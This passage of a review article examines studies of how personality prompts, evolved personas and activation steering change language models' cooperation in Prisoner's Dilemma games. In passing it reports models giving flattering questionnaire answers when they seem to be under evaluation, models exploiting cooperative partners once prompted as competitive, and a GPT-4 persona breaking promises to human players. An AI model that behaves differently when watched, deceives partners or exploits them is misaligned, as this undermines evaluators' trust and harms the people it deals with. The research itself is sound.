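| Human adults | 3.98 | 3.55 | 3.18 | 3.66 | 3.04 |
| Human standard deviation | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The models score about 0.8 human standard deviations above the human average on agreeableness and more than one below it on neuroticism. Sakai and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned a bias towards socially desirable answers from their training data. This is a known problem with such questionnaires. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites earlier work in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 gave more flattering answers when they inferred that someone was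 evaluating them, and the effect was stronger in newer models. The scores here show only a hint of such a trend. GPT-5 scores higher than the older models on conscientiousness, but no higher on agreeableness and slightly higher on neuroticism.

Each model's scores varied little over the 20 runs, with standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.39. Sakai and colleagues take this as a sign that each model has a stable personality, since the human standard deviations are much larger. But the human figures measure how much people differ from one another, so they can't be compared with the variation in one model's answers over 20 runs. The proper comparison would be with one person taking the test 20 times.

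### What the models read before playing

The main text of the article describes the personality prompt as a list of five traits with their scores. The full wording, in the appendix to the preprint that Sakai and colleagues posted in January 2026, contains a good deal more. It gives a sentence for each trait, chosen by the band in which the score falls. For agreeableness, the five sentences amount to this:

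| Agreeableness score | Description in the prompt |
|---|---|
| 1.0–1.5 | Highly competitive and sceptical, confrontational, strongly puts self-interest first |
| 1.5–2.5 | Competitive and sceptical, generally puts self-interest first |
| 2.5–3.5 | Balances cooperation with standing up for itself |
| 3.5–4.5 | Generally cooperative and trusting, puts harmony and others' well-being first |
| 4.5–5.0 | Highly cooperative and trusting, strongly puts harmony and others' well-being first |

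The prompt then asks for choices that feel "natural and authentic to your personality profile".

If the published experiments used the same wording, the prompts in the personality-informed condition gave scores and also described all three models as "generally cooperative and trusting" before they chose between moves labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect". A profile with the average human agreeableness score of 3.66 would have produced the same description, so it isn't specific to these models.

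### Play with and without the scores

Each model played 100 ten-round games against each of the five fixed strategies with the personality prompt and another 100 without it, for a total of 3,000 games. Each game ran in a fresh session, and the prompt stated the number of rounds.

The three models played differently even without personality information. GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated fairly often with ALLD and RANDOM, and GPT-4o cooperated less with both. GPT-5 cooperated about as much as GPT-4o with ALLD but far less with RANDOM. It also cooperated somewhat less than GPT-4o with ALLC, TFT and GRIM because it frequently defected in the last round, as it did in Pal and colleagues' ten-round matches.

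Every model's average cooperation rate rose when the prompt included its personality scores, but the change varied by opponent. The table gives a t value for each change, which is the change divided by its uncertainty. Changes with t values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Opponent | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | not significant | no increase reported | 4.61 |
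| ALLD | 12.93 | 31.48 | 2.73 |
| RANDOM | 7.48 | 25.53 | 6.22 |
| TFT | not significant | no increase reported | 5.38 |
| GRIM | not significant | no increase reported | 4.94 |

A small change can produce a large t value if a model plays nearly the same way in every game. The article mostly shows the cooperation rates in charts, but some can be calculated from the test statistics. In a ten-round game, the rate can only be a multiple of 10%. GPT-4o's t value of 31.48 against ALLD is exactly what we would get if it cooperated once in every game without the scores, and with them cooperated twice in 84 games and three times in the other 16. The same assumption also gives a second published t value, 58.62, from a later comparison with a condition in which GPT-4o never cooperated. So its cooperation with ALLD very probably rose from 10% to 21.6%.

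A similar calculation puts GPT-4o's rise against RANDOM at about 54 percentage points, assuming its play against the other three opponents didn't change. For GPT-5 against ALLD, the published statistics fit one extra cooperative move in 7 of the 100 games, a rise of 0.7 percentage points from about 10%. The researchers don't report these reconstructed figures, but they match the published values to the last digit.

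Each extra cooperative move lowers a player's score by 1 point against ALLD and by 1.5 on average against RANDOM, so with the personality prompt GPT-4o lost a little over 1 point per game against ALLD and about 8 against RANDOM. Sakai and colleagues describe the losses of both older models as greater vulnerability to exploitation. That description fits GPT-4o's small loss against ALLD. It fits the loss against RANDOM less well, because about two-thirds of that loss comes from rounds in which RANDOM cooperated and GPT-4o passed up the higher payoff for defecting.

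The researchers take the larger rise in cooperation against RANDOM as a sign that GPT-4o distinguishes pure defectors from opponents who might reciprocate. GPT-4o may well be responding to RANDOM's occasional cooperative moves. But RANDOM never reciprocates, and cooperating with it loses more points than cooperating with a pure defector.

GPT-5 responded differently. Its cooperation with ALLD barely changed and its cooperation with RANDOM rose only modestly, while its cooperation with ALLC, TFT and GRIM approached 100%. Sakai and colleagues call this a more selective response and take it as evidence that newer models can follow a personality prompt and still play well. They are right that GPT-5 followed the prompt, but the claim that it still played well needs qualifying, because it also lost points. With the three friendly opponents, it mainly gave up defecting in the last round, which is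 worth 2 points against each of them and which they would not have punished.

This result also depends on GPT-5 knowing which round was the last. GPT-5 cooperated steadily in Pal and colleagues' open-ended matches, so without that knowledge it would probably have cooperated almost fully with ALLC, TFT and GRIM from the start, and the personality prompt could hardly have increased its cooperation with them.

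### One trait at a time

In the third experiment, Sakai and colleagues changed one personality score at a time to 1 or 5 and left the other four at their measured values. Five traits and two extremes gave ten conditions per model, each with 500 games. They compared the results with the personality-informed condition instead of the condition that gave only the rules.

| Score changed | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
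|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness to 1 | Less cooperation with every opponent | 0% with every opponent | 0% with every opponent |
| Agreeableness to 5 | Small overall change, not significant for any single opponent | More with ALLD and RANDOM | More cooperation, but a smaller rise than GPT-4o's with ALLD and RANDOM |
| Extraversion to 1 | Less, notably with ALLD and RANDOM | No overall change | Changed with every opponent |
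| Extraversion to 5 | No overall change | More with ALLD | Changed with every opponent |
| Conscientiousness to 1 | Less with ALLD and RANDOM | More with ALLD | Changed with every opponent |
| Conscientiousness to 5 | No overall change | Slightly less with ALLD | Changed with ALLC, RANDOM and TFT |
| Openness to 1 | No overall change | Less with ALLD and RANDOM | Changed with ALLC and GRIM only |
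| Openness to 5 | No overall change | No overall change | Changed with ALLC and RANDOM |
| Neuroticism to 1 | Small overall change | No overall change | Changed with all except ALLD |
| Neuroticism to 5 | No overall change | No overall change | Changed with ALLC, TFT and GRIM |

Agreeableness affects cooperation most. With agreeableness set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated in 5,000 moves each, not even in the opening round or against ALLC, which always cooperates. The size of the change in score can't explain this, because lowering openness to 1 is a larger drop (more than 3.5 points, compared with a little over 3 for agreeableness) and has far less effect.

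The wording can at least partly explain why agreeableness had the largest effect. Only the agreeableness sentences mention cooperation or self-interest. The conscientiousness sentences are about planning and the openness sentences are about new ideas, so a model that only followed the text would react most to agreeableness. The experiment therefore shows that a description containing words like "cooperative" or "self-interest" governs a model's cooperation, but it can't show that agreeableness as a psychological trait does.

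The other traits had some odd effects. A conscientiousness score of 1, which the prompt describes as spontaneous and flexible, made GPT-3.5-turbo cooperate less with ALLD and GPT-4o cooperate more. In people, a personality trait should affect behaviour more consistently.

GPT-5's measured openness and conscientiousness are both 4.69, already in the top band, so raising either to 5 leaves the descriptive sentence unchanged and alters only the number beside it. Stranger still, both changes had a statistically significant effect on GPT-5's play (p < 0.001 for openness and p = 0.0015 for conscientiousness). This is less likely to be a response to the difference in personality between a score of 4.69 and one of 5 than a sign that GPT-5's play shifts a little with almost any change to the prompt, which 500 games per condition are enough to detect. Some of the other small but significant effects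 in the table may have the same cause.

### Does the score describe the model or instruct it?

The agreeableness scores are too close together to distinguish the three models' behaviour. They are 4.24, 4.27 and 4.27, but without the personality prompt the models clearly differ in how they play against ALLD and RANDOM. Three models are also too few to establish a correlation.

Agreeableness also predicts prosocial behaviour in people, but only weakly. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) pooled the results of economic games and found a correlation of 0.12 between the two, across 128 samples with 24,282 people. In social dilemma games, which include the Prisoner's Dilemma, the correlation was 0.07, so agreeableness accounts for about half a percent of the variation between players. The correlations for conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism were practically zero. The order of the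 traits is roughly the same in people as in the models, with agreeableness first, but the effect is far smaller in people, and no human study gives reason to expect disagreeable people to switch to constant defection.

Honesty-humility, a trait in the rival six-trait HEXACO model but not in the Big Five, is the better predictor of prosocial behaviour in people. It correlated at 0.20 with that behaviour in the data of Thielmann and colleagues, who link it to situations in which one person can exploit another. It might therefore have been a better starting point for a study of exploitation.

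Other work suggests that the problem goes beyond this game. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 language models the Big Five Inventory and a self-control questionnaire, then tested them on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). About 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from human studies, compared with 50% expected by chance.

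Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, repeated the exercise with 11 models. They left each model's answers in the conversation while it did the task, which gave the questionnaire the best chance of predicting behaviour. Only 3 of 88 Big Five tests were significant, fewer than the four or so that chance alone should produce, and only one of the three went in the expected direction. Asking models about the specific behaviour worked better. Their stated intentions in a sycophancy task correlated at 0.47 with what they then did. But the correlation was −0.07 when the task was in a separate conversation, where the models could not see their earlier answers. So the answers seem to have mattered because they were in the prompt, not because they revealed a lasting disposition.

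That fits the Prisoner's Dilemma results. Sakai and colleagues measured the models' personality scores and their play in separate sessions. The scores affected play only when a model was shown them, and even then, a score that accurately described its play should have had no effect. The simplest explanation is that the models treated the profile as an instruction.

The profile might instead describe a real disposition that the bare rules suppress. The baseline prompt covers only payoffs, so reminding a model of its agreeableness might bring it back to how it usually behaves. The third experiment counts against this. GPT-4o and GPT-5 fully adopted an agreeableness score of 1, although it contradicted their questionnaire answers. Whether a score was true made no visible difference to whether they acted on it. A direct test would give each model another model's scores, give the numbers without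 the sentences, or replace "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels. Without such controls, it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the personality and how much from the word "cooperative".

One finding seems to conflict with these results. Han and colleagues also gave their models an agreeable persona, using three styles of prompt. The models then rated themselves as far more agreeable, but their sycophancy hardly changed, or changed inconsistently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agreeableness prompt changed behaviour drastically. Both studies used GPT-4o, so the difference is more likely due to the task than to the models. In the sycophancy test, the model answers a moral question, then gets it again along with a user's conflicting opinion, and being "agreeable" doesn't clearly call for a change of answer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of the two choices is to cooperate, which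 is close to what "agreeable" means.

### Uniform defection, and whether it counts as exploitation

The models adjusted to their opponents, and Sakai and colleagues see this as context-sensitive decision-making rather than mere compliance with the prompt. They argue that a model that simply matched high agreeableness to cooperation would cooperate uniformly. They conclude that a personality prompt biases behaviour without determining it.

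At an agreeableness of 1, though, GPT-4o and GPT-5 behave completely uniformly, which looks like prompt matching by the researchers' own test. The test is also too strict. Someone who follows an instruction to be "generally cooperative" doesn't have to cooperate with an opponent who defects every time. "Think about fair outcomes", one of the sentences that Pal and colleagues added, is an instruction too, and most of their models still punished exploitation when given it. A model can follow a prompt and react to its opponent at the same time, so evidence that it reacts is not evidence that it isn't following the prompt.

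The difference between the two extremes may come from the game itself. Always defecting is an obvious way to put self-interest first, and a model can do it without knowing anything about its opponent. But being "cooperative and trusting" leaves open what to do after a betrayal.

Sakai and colleagues also write that the models did not clearly exploit others, even under personality manipulation, and suggest that safety training may be the reason. This is hard to reconcile with their own results. A model that never cooperates with ALLC, which always cooperates, gets 5 points in every round and leaves its partner with nothing, which is clear exploitation. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each did this in all 100 games. A single line about being competitive was enough to produce this behavior despite any safety training. GPT-5's last-round defections without the personality prompt are a milder form of exploitation,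 since each also gained it 5 points at a cooperating partner's expense.

This is hard to see in the average payoff, because points gained by exploiting the weakest opponent partly offset points lost against other opponents. The table shows what some simple ways of playing would score over ten rounds against each of the five strategies, with averages for RANDOM.

| Way of playing | ALLC | ALLD | RANDOM | TFT | GRIM | Total |
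|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 105 |
| Always defect (GPT-4o and GPT-5 at agreeableness 1) | 50 | 10 | 30 | 14 | 14 | 118 |
| GRIM | 30 | 9 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 126 |
| GRIM, but defect in round ten | 32 | 9 | 27 | 32 | 32 | 132 |

Against this line-up, constant defection beats constant cooperation by 13 points. It earns 20 points more against ALLC but far fewer against TFT and GRIM, which stop cooperating after the first round. In their preprint, Sakai and colleagues report that GPT-4o earned its lowest average payoff at an agreeableness of 5, so the most agreeable GPT-4o did worse than the one that never cooperated. With more opponents like TFT, the order would reverse, so these averages reflect the choice of opponents as much as the value of being agreeable.

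### How much the contrast between generations can bear

The claim that has attracted most attention is that older models let themselves be exploited when given their own personality scores, while newer ones cooperate selectively. Sakai and colleagues state that they ran statistical tests only within each model, so the comparison between models relies on viewing their charts side by side.

The contrast between GPT-4o and GPT-5 holds up better than that suggests, because their profiles are nearly the same. In the preprint's wording, they differ in one sentence, which calls GPT-4o "generally" organised and disciplined and GPT-5 "highly" so. When the researchers raised GPT-4o's conscientiousness to 5 in the third experiment, it received the same five sentences that GPT-5 had received in the personality-informed condition. Judging by the test statistic, GPT-4o's cooperation with ALLD then fell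 by only about 1 percentage point, to roughly 20%, compared with about 11% for GPT-5.

This explanation fits GPT-3.5-turbo less well. It cooperated the most with ALLD and RANDOM before it had any personality information, so the prompt can't be the cause of its weakness. Relative to each model's own variability, the prompt affected GPT-4o far more than the other two models, so its effect did not shrink steadily from one model to the next. Sakai and colleagues write that high agreeableness added less cooperation with exploitative opponents in each new generation. But raising agreeableness from its measured value to 5 did not significantly change GPT-3.5-turbo's cooperation with any single opponent, while it clearly increased GPT-4o's cooperation with both ALLD and RANDOM.

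Nine of the ten extreme profiles significantly changed GPT-5's overall cooperation rate, compared with six for GPT-4o and five for GPT-3.5-turbo, so GPT-5 is not less sensitive to personality prompts in general. It differs from the other two models in that a friendly profile did little to make it cooperate with a player who always defects, although a hostile profile changed its play as completely as it changed GPT-4o's.

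The settings make it harder to say why. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o ran at a temperature of 0.7, a moderate level of randomness. GPT-5 has no comparable setting, and the researchers ran it at minimum reasoning effort. They tried other temperatures and levels of reasoning, but report those results only for the questionnaire, where average scores hardly changed. They connect GPT-5's last-round defections with earlier findings that reasoning makes models more self-interested, although GPT-5 was reasoning as little as its settings allow in these games. People who use GPT-5 for negotiation or planning would probably let it reason for longer, and these experiments don't show how it would then respond to a personality profile.

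All three models also come from one company. Hedrih (2026), covering the study for the news site PsyPost in *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, cautions that a model's behaviour depends on how its maker shaped it, so the findings may not apply to other models or even to other versions of these. There is some reason to take this seriously, because Claude Sonnet 4 became a constant defector when Pal and colleagues instructed it to maximise points, but GPT-5 did not.

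## Other ways of giving a model a persona

Sakai and colleagues put the word "cooperative" into their personality prompts and called one move "Cooperate", so the matching words alone could explain much of the effect. Other researchers have given models fictional characters, personality types or bare numbers, or have changed the model's internal state without naming a trait in the game. Some also gave the moves neutral names, which makes it easier to tell a real change in play from a response to a hint about which move to choose.

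### Characters described in words

Phelps and Russell wrote three opening prompts for each of their five roles and tested them on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. The altruistic characters included a selfless philanthropist, and the competitive ones included a ruthless equities trader. The control prompts described the model as a helpful assistant or a participant in an experiment, or gave it no role. Games lasted six rounds, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0 and moves labelled with words such as "Green" and "Blue". The opponents were ALLC, ALLD, TFT and a version of TFT that defects first.

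| Role | Average cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% |
| Cooperative | 62% |
| Control | 56% |
| Selfish | 41% |
| Competitive | 34% |

The order is as expected, so a persona can change play even when no move is called "cooperate". But the effect is modest compared with that in GPT-4o and GPT-5, which always defected at an agreeableness of 1. GPT-3.5 refused to play or gave an unusable answer in about 10% of the games, most often in the control and competitive groups, so the smaller differences are a little doubtful.

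The altruistic characters were easy to exploit. In the newest of the three versions, they cooperated at least 75% of the time even with ALLD. Against ALLD, constant defection would have earned 18 points, while cooperating in three-quarters of the rounds earns 4.5. The cooperative characters were better at telling opponents apart, and cooperated much more with ordinary TFT than with ALLD. However, they treated the TFT that opened with a defection much like ALLD, although it would have cooperated in the round after they did.

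*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) used fuller characters and newer models. Four small open models (Ministral 3, Phi-4, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4) played characters from 20 short biographies, such as a car salesman who always thinks of his own gain and a teacher who keeps her word. Split or Steal is the Prisoner's Dilemma with 5/3/1/0 payoffs and different names for the moves. The partner was always GPT-4.1 mini, with no persona and no instructions on how to play. The two players exchanged remarks in Portuguese before each choice.

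Each character played one game per model at each of two temperature settings, for a total of 160 games of 15 rounds each. Both players split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Both stole in the remaining 15% or so.

Both the model and the persona affected play. Phi-4 and Ministral split in every round of most of their games, while the two Gemma models varied their play much more. A persona therefore had little room to change play in half of the games.

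Leon and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 rate the characters on the Big Five, and grouped them by their most prominent trait. The agreeable and conscientious groups cooperated most consistently, and the group high in openness exploited its partner most. That group has only two members, one emotionally detached and the other a gambler, so its result is weak evidence about openness.

The conscientious group includes a woman who trains to win and always wants to be ahead. The partner's play isn't a fixed baseline, and Ministral often revealed its decision at the end of its remarks, before the partner had chosen.

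### Types and numbers

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) used personas from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular scheme that sorts people into 16 types by four either-or distinctions. One of these separates "thinking" types, who decide by logic, from "feeling" types, who care more about harmony with others. A small, 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 played every pairing of the 16 types ten times, for 20 rounds each time, with the usual payoffs.

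| | Cooperation rate | Average points over 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking types | 21.7% | 45.5 |
| Feeling types | 76.4% | 41.2 |
| Two players who always cooperate | 100% | 60 |
| Two players who always defect | 0% | 20 |

The largest difference was between types that combine thinking with intuition and types that combine feeling with intuition. Two thinking-intuition players mostly defected against each other and scored poorly, while two feeling-intuition players mostly cooperated and scored well. In mixed pairs, the thinking player exploited the feeling player, which kept cooperating.

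Thinking types gained surprisingly little from this. If each group had cooperated at its average rate against every opponent, thinking types would have averaged about 53 points and feeling types about 36. The actual gap was only about 4 points, so the players must have adjusted somewhat to their opponents. Each prompt also named the opponent's type, and removing the record of past rounds hardly changed the overall cooperation rate, so the players may have been responding to that label.

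The difference between thinking and feeling types also appeared with two other models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, and when Qiu replaced his descriptions with official Myers-Briggs text. Introverts cooperated slightly more than extraverts (52% and 46%), and the other two distinctions had no significant effect.

Qiu then placed 50 agents in a network where a few have many connections and most have few. When types were assigned at random, the cooperation rate was 44%. It rose to 68% when the five best-connected agents had an outgoing feeling type, and fell to 28% when they had an outgoing thinking type. Those five take part in a large share of all the games, so some of the difference comes from their own play rather than their influence on others.

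A persona can also consist of numbers alone, with no sentences describing the character. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash controlled 100 agents that moved around a plane and played with whoever was nearby. Each prompt listed five Big Five scores between 0 and 1, with a note that 0.5 is the human average. When agents could see their last encounter with each neighbour, agreeableness correlated with cooperation at 0.55 and neuroticism at −0.23.

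A correlation of 0.55 means that agreeableness accounts for about 30% of the variation in cooperation between agents, compared with about half a percent in human social dilemmas. So the name of the trait with a number beside it is enough to change Gemini's play, without a phrase like "cooperative and trusting". The moves were still called "Cooperate" and "Defect", though, so the overlap in wording remains. *Assessing Behavioral Alignment of Personality-Driven Generative Agents in Social Dilemma Games* likewise reports that stating the strength of an agent's traits can change its play.

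When Hishiki and colleagues removed the personality scores, cooperation rose from 26% to 83%. This looks like the opposite of what Sakai and colleagues found, but the OpenAI models in that study received their own high agreeableness scores, whereas Hishiki and colleagues drew scores at random around the human average, so some agents were disagreeable or anxious. Hishiki and colleagues think that distrust spreads from these agents. Alternatively, a middling score may make Gemini less friendly than it is by default. When agents had no record of past encounters, cooperation was 90% with personality scores and 96% without them, which favours the first explanation.

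### Changing the network instead of the prompt

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can change these numbers while the model is running, which is known as activation steering. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, did this with Mistral-Nemo, an open model with 12 billion parameters. For agreeableness, the procedure works as follows:

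1. Take a set of neutral, unfinished sentences and make two copies of each. Begin one copy with a statement that the model's personality is 100% agreeable, and the other with a statement that it is 0% agreeable.
2. Run both copies through the model, record the activations at every layer, and subtract one set from the other.
3. At each layer, use principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most. This direction is the trait vector, *v*.
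4. During the game, add 3.5 times the trait vector to the activations, *h*, in a band of middle layers, so that *h* becomes *h* + 3.5*v*. Repeat this for every word or part of a word that the model writes. To make the model less agreeable, push in the opposite direction.

The game prompt contains no personality information. Mistral-Nemo wrote out its reasoning before each move. When steered toward higher agreeableness, it wrote about kindness and harmony, whereas the unsteered model wrote about the worst case.

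The payoffs were years in prison, so lower scores were better. Each player served 1 year if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector went free and the cooperator served 5. Games lasted ten rounds, and the table gives medians.

| | Unsteered | Steered towards agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with ALLD | 0% | 44% |
| Defection in response to a defection by RANDOM | 100% | 25% |
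| Cooperation when RANDOM cooperated after defecting | 0% | 75% |
| Announcing one move and making the other | 70% | 0–10% |

Each cooperative move against ALLD adds 2 years to the sentence, so a cooperation rate of 44% adds about 9 years to the 30 from constant defection. Steering towards agreeableness, conscientiousness or openness also ended most unprovoked defection against ALLC, but agreeableness raised cooperation with ALLD the most. It is therefore unlikely that steering of this strength would have raised cooperation with ALLD as much regardless of the trait.

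Ong and colleagues then let steered models play each other, with a chance to announce their moves beforehand. Two agreeable players together served 60% fewer years in prison than two unsteered ones. A pair can serve between 20 and 60 years over ten rounds, so the unsteered pair served at least 50 years and the agreeable pair at most 24, which is close to full cooperation. But agreeable and conscientious players also did worst relative to their partners.

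Steering avoids the simplest objection to persona prompts, that the model is just following an instruction in the game prompt. But the trait vector is still derived from prompts, by contrasting "100% agreeable" with "0% agreeable", so adding it may well have the same effect inside the network as reading such a prompt. Ong and colleagues also chose the steering strength of 3.5 to maximise the effect, so the size of these changes shows how far one small model can be pushed, but not how it would respond to weaker steering.

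### Personas that evolve

Researchers write most personas themselves, but *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (Suzuki and Arita, 2024) evolved them in a population of 30 agents. Each agent had a personality described in about ten words, and Llama 2 chose a move for that personality after each of the 16 possible histories of two rounds. The agents then played according to these stored answers, with payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0. Agents with more points had more offspring, and Llama 2 occasionally reworded a personality to make it slightly more cooperative or more selfish.

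Over 1,000 generations and 15 runs, cooperation averaged 31%. Populations defected for long periods, with occasional cooperative phases. In one run, cooperation stayed near 5% until about generation 300, climbed to 75% by generation 850 and fell to 15% within another 50 generations. In a control version without language, mutations changed the 16 stored moves directly, and cooperation averaged 50%. Rewording a sentence can change many of the 16 moves at once, so a population of sentences sometimes stays stable for a long time and then changes abruptly.

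Agents with friendly words in their personalities did not always play cooperatively. Those whose personality contained the word "caring" exploited a cooperating opponent in about 25% of rounds, one of the highest figures for any common word. One such personality was "Prioritizes personal growth and recognition, genuinely caring for others' feelings." "Caring" was also among the five words with the highest average scores.

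In *Dynamic Personality in LLM Agents*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed two parts of this design. The models reworded personalities without being told to make them kinder or more selfish, and after each generation the higher-scoring half of the agents replaced the lower-scoring half. The models also chose their moves during play, and the program reversed 5% of their choices at random, so a 95% cooperation rate was effectively full cooperation.

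Most populations ended up near 95% or near 5% cooperation. With GLM-4-Air, 25 of 50 runs settled into cooperation and 22 into defection. With DeepSeek-V3, 10 of 16 runs settled into cooperation and 5 into defection, and the split became 15 to 0 when Zeng and colleagues doubled the mutation rate. Agents with the same initial personality could end up at opposite extremes, depending on small early changes in wording.

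Zeng and colleagues describe these end states as stable, but their runs lasted only 50 generations, and they counted a population as settled once it had stayed at one extreme for little more than ten. By that standard, the run that Suzuki and Arita describe would have counted as settled defection hundreds of generations before it turned cooperative, so the two experiments may conflict less than they seem to.

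### Which persona wins people's cooperation

Most of these personas faced programs or other models. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 Chinese students play for money, either with each other or with GPT-4. GPT-4 had one of three personas:

- The cooperative persona aimed for the best joint result.
- The selfish persona cared only about its own points.
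- The fair persona balanced its own interest with the common interest, giving its own slightly more weight.

The moves were called A and B, and the prompts never told GPT-4 which to choose. Students played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and the partners exchanged messages before choosing. This is not strictly a repeated game, because nobody could reward or punish the same partner later.

People usually cooperate less with machines than with other people. But students who knew they were playing with a machine cooperated with the fair persona about as much as other students did with each other. Their cooperation was about half a standard deviation lower with the cooperative persona and about one standard deviation lower with the selfish one. The results were similar when students did not know what kind of partner they had.

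The cooperative persona almost always cooperated and kept its promises, which made it safe to exploit. When students who had played with it were asked what other participants would do, some expected them to cooperate in return and others expected them to take advantage of it. Students who had played with the fair persona expected the most cooperation from others, even though that persona sometimes broke a promise.

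Wang and colleagues suggest that people respond to a partner who is willing to cooperate but not unconditionally. They also found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises. This is only a correlation, and the personas also differed in what they wrote, so breaking a few promises would not necessarily make a cooperative agent more successful.

### Do questionnaire scores predict play?

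In tasks other than the Prisoner's Dilemma, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues found that models' questionnaire scores predicted their behavior poorly when the models had no persona. The scores predict behavior better when a model is assigned a persona.

Zeng and colleagues gave their evolving agents a Big Five questionnaire. They sorted the agents into two groups by their scores alone, then checked whether the groups matched the agents that mostly cooperated and those that mostly defected. Sorting by openness alone classified 92.9% of agents correctly with GLM-4-Air, and sorting by agreeableness classified 78.9% correctly with DeepSeek-V3. A numerical summary of the wording of each agent's personality did about equally well, at 92.5% and 79.0%. An agent's questionnaire answers and moves both come from the same sentence in the prompt, so the questionnaire mostly repeats information already in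 that sentence.

In *Predictive Validity of LLM Personality Reports* (March 2026), Huang and Hadfi compared agents' ratings of their own personality with ratings by other agents. They gave agents personas made of Big Five adjectives and had each agent rate itself on 50 statements. Other agents then talked with it and rated it on the same statements. Finally, the agents played five two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, for ten rounds each.

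The table shows how much of the variation in behaviour a single trait explained. The figures for cooperation and forgiveness combine results from the Prisoner's Dilemma and two games in which the players' interests conflict less.

| Behaviour | Best trait in self-reports | Best trait in observer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Extraversion, 4.8% | Agreeableness, 8.7% |
| Forgiveness | Conscientiousness, 4.9% | Agreeableness, 9.7% |

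Observers' ratings predicted cooperation better than the agents' own answers did, and the trait that predicted it was agreeableness, as one would expect. Self-reports did relatively better at predicting total points in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Using both together gave the best predictions, unsurprisingly, since a regression with more predictors fits the same data at least as well. With either source, a single trait left more than 90% of the variation unexplained.

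The personas probably explain why these results are weaker than those of Zeng and colleagues. Their agents all started with sentences somewhere between selfish and collaborative, so the personas differed mainly in what the game measures. Huang and Hadfi varied all five traits, most of which have little to do with cooperation. A questionnaire score can thus predict play fairly well when a prompt has given the model a character relevant to the game. These results do not show that the score reflects a disposition the model had before the prompt.

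### Where agreeableness helps and where it costs

A more agreeable persona makes a model cooperate more, whether researchers use sentences, numbers or steering. The other traits have less consistent effects. Conscientiousness made Mistral-Nemo more honest and less likely to start defecting, but it had small or contradictory effects on the OpenAI models that Sakai and colleagues studied. The size of any effect also depends on the model. For example, cooperation was nearly constant in Phi-4 and Ministral.

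Agreeableness is good for a group and often bad for the player who has it. Suppose that a share *x* of a large population always cooperates and the rest always defect, with the usual payoffs. Each defector then earns 1 + *x* points a round more than each cooperator. But the average over everyone is

1 + 3*x* − *x*²,

which rises steadily from 1 point when nobody cooperates to 3 when everybody does. This is roughly the pattern in the results of Qiu and of Ong and colleagues, where agreeable pairs did well together and agreeable individuals lost to less agreeable partners.

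An agreeable persona doesn't lower a player's own score among players who reciprocate, such as TFT. It lowers the score considerably against ALLD or anyone looking for an easy target, which included some of the students who played against the cooperative version of GPT-4. A persona based on fairness seems safer when some opponents reciprocate and others exploit. It won the most cooperation from people, and most of the models that Pal and colleagues told to think about fair outcomes still punished exploitation.

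## What a model is told about the other player

A persona describes the model that is playing. Facts about the other player ought to matter more, because the best way to play a repeated game depends on how the opponent will react.

Suppose a player in a ten-round game thinks the opponent plays TFT with probability *p* and ALLD otherwise. Playing TFT earns 30 points against TFT and 9 against ALLD, while always defecting earns 14 and 10. TFT is the better of the two when

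30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 14*p* + 10(1 − *p*),

which holds whenever *p* is above 1/17, or about 6%. So a warning that the opponent is probably selfish should rarely stop a player from trying cooperation once.

A favorable description of the other player is harder to interpret than an unfavorable one. A "cooperative" opponent may cooperate only if the model does, in which case the model scores more by cooperating. But the opponent may also cooperate unconditionally (ALLC), and then constant defection scores more. An accurate description of a kind player can therefore lead a model to exploit that player. GPT-4 chose constant defection when Akata and colleagues told it in advance what a forgiving program would do.

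A false description does limited damage if the model checks it against the opponent's moves. Over ten rounds against an opponent that always defects (ALLD), a tit-for-tat (TFT) player who wrongly believes the opponent is friendly scores 1 point less than if it had always defected, while a player who keeps believing this and cooperating scores 10 points less. In a single-round game, the model has no earlier moves to check the description against.

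### Selfish and cooperative opponents

Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, ran ten-round games between two agents based on the same model. Each agent's prompt described it as either "cooperative" or "selfish". The results cover GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, with prompts in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. Scores were penalties, so lower was better: each player got 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10.

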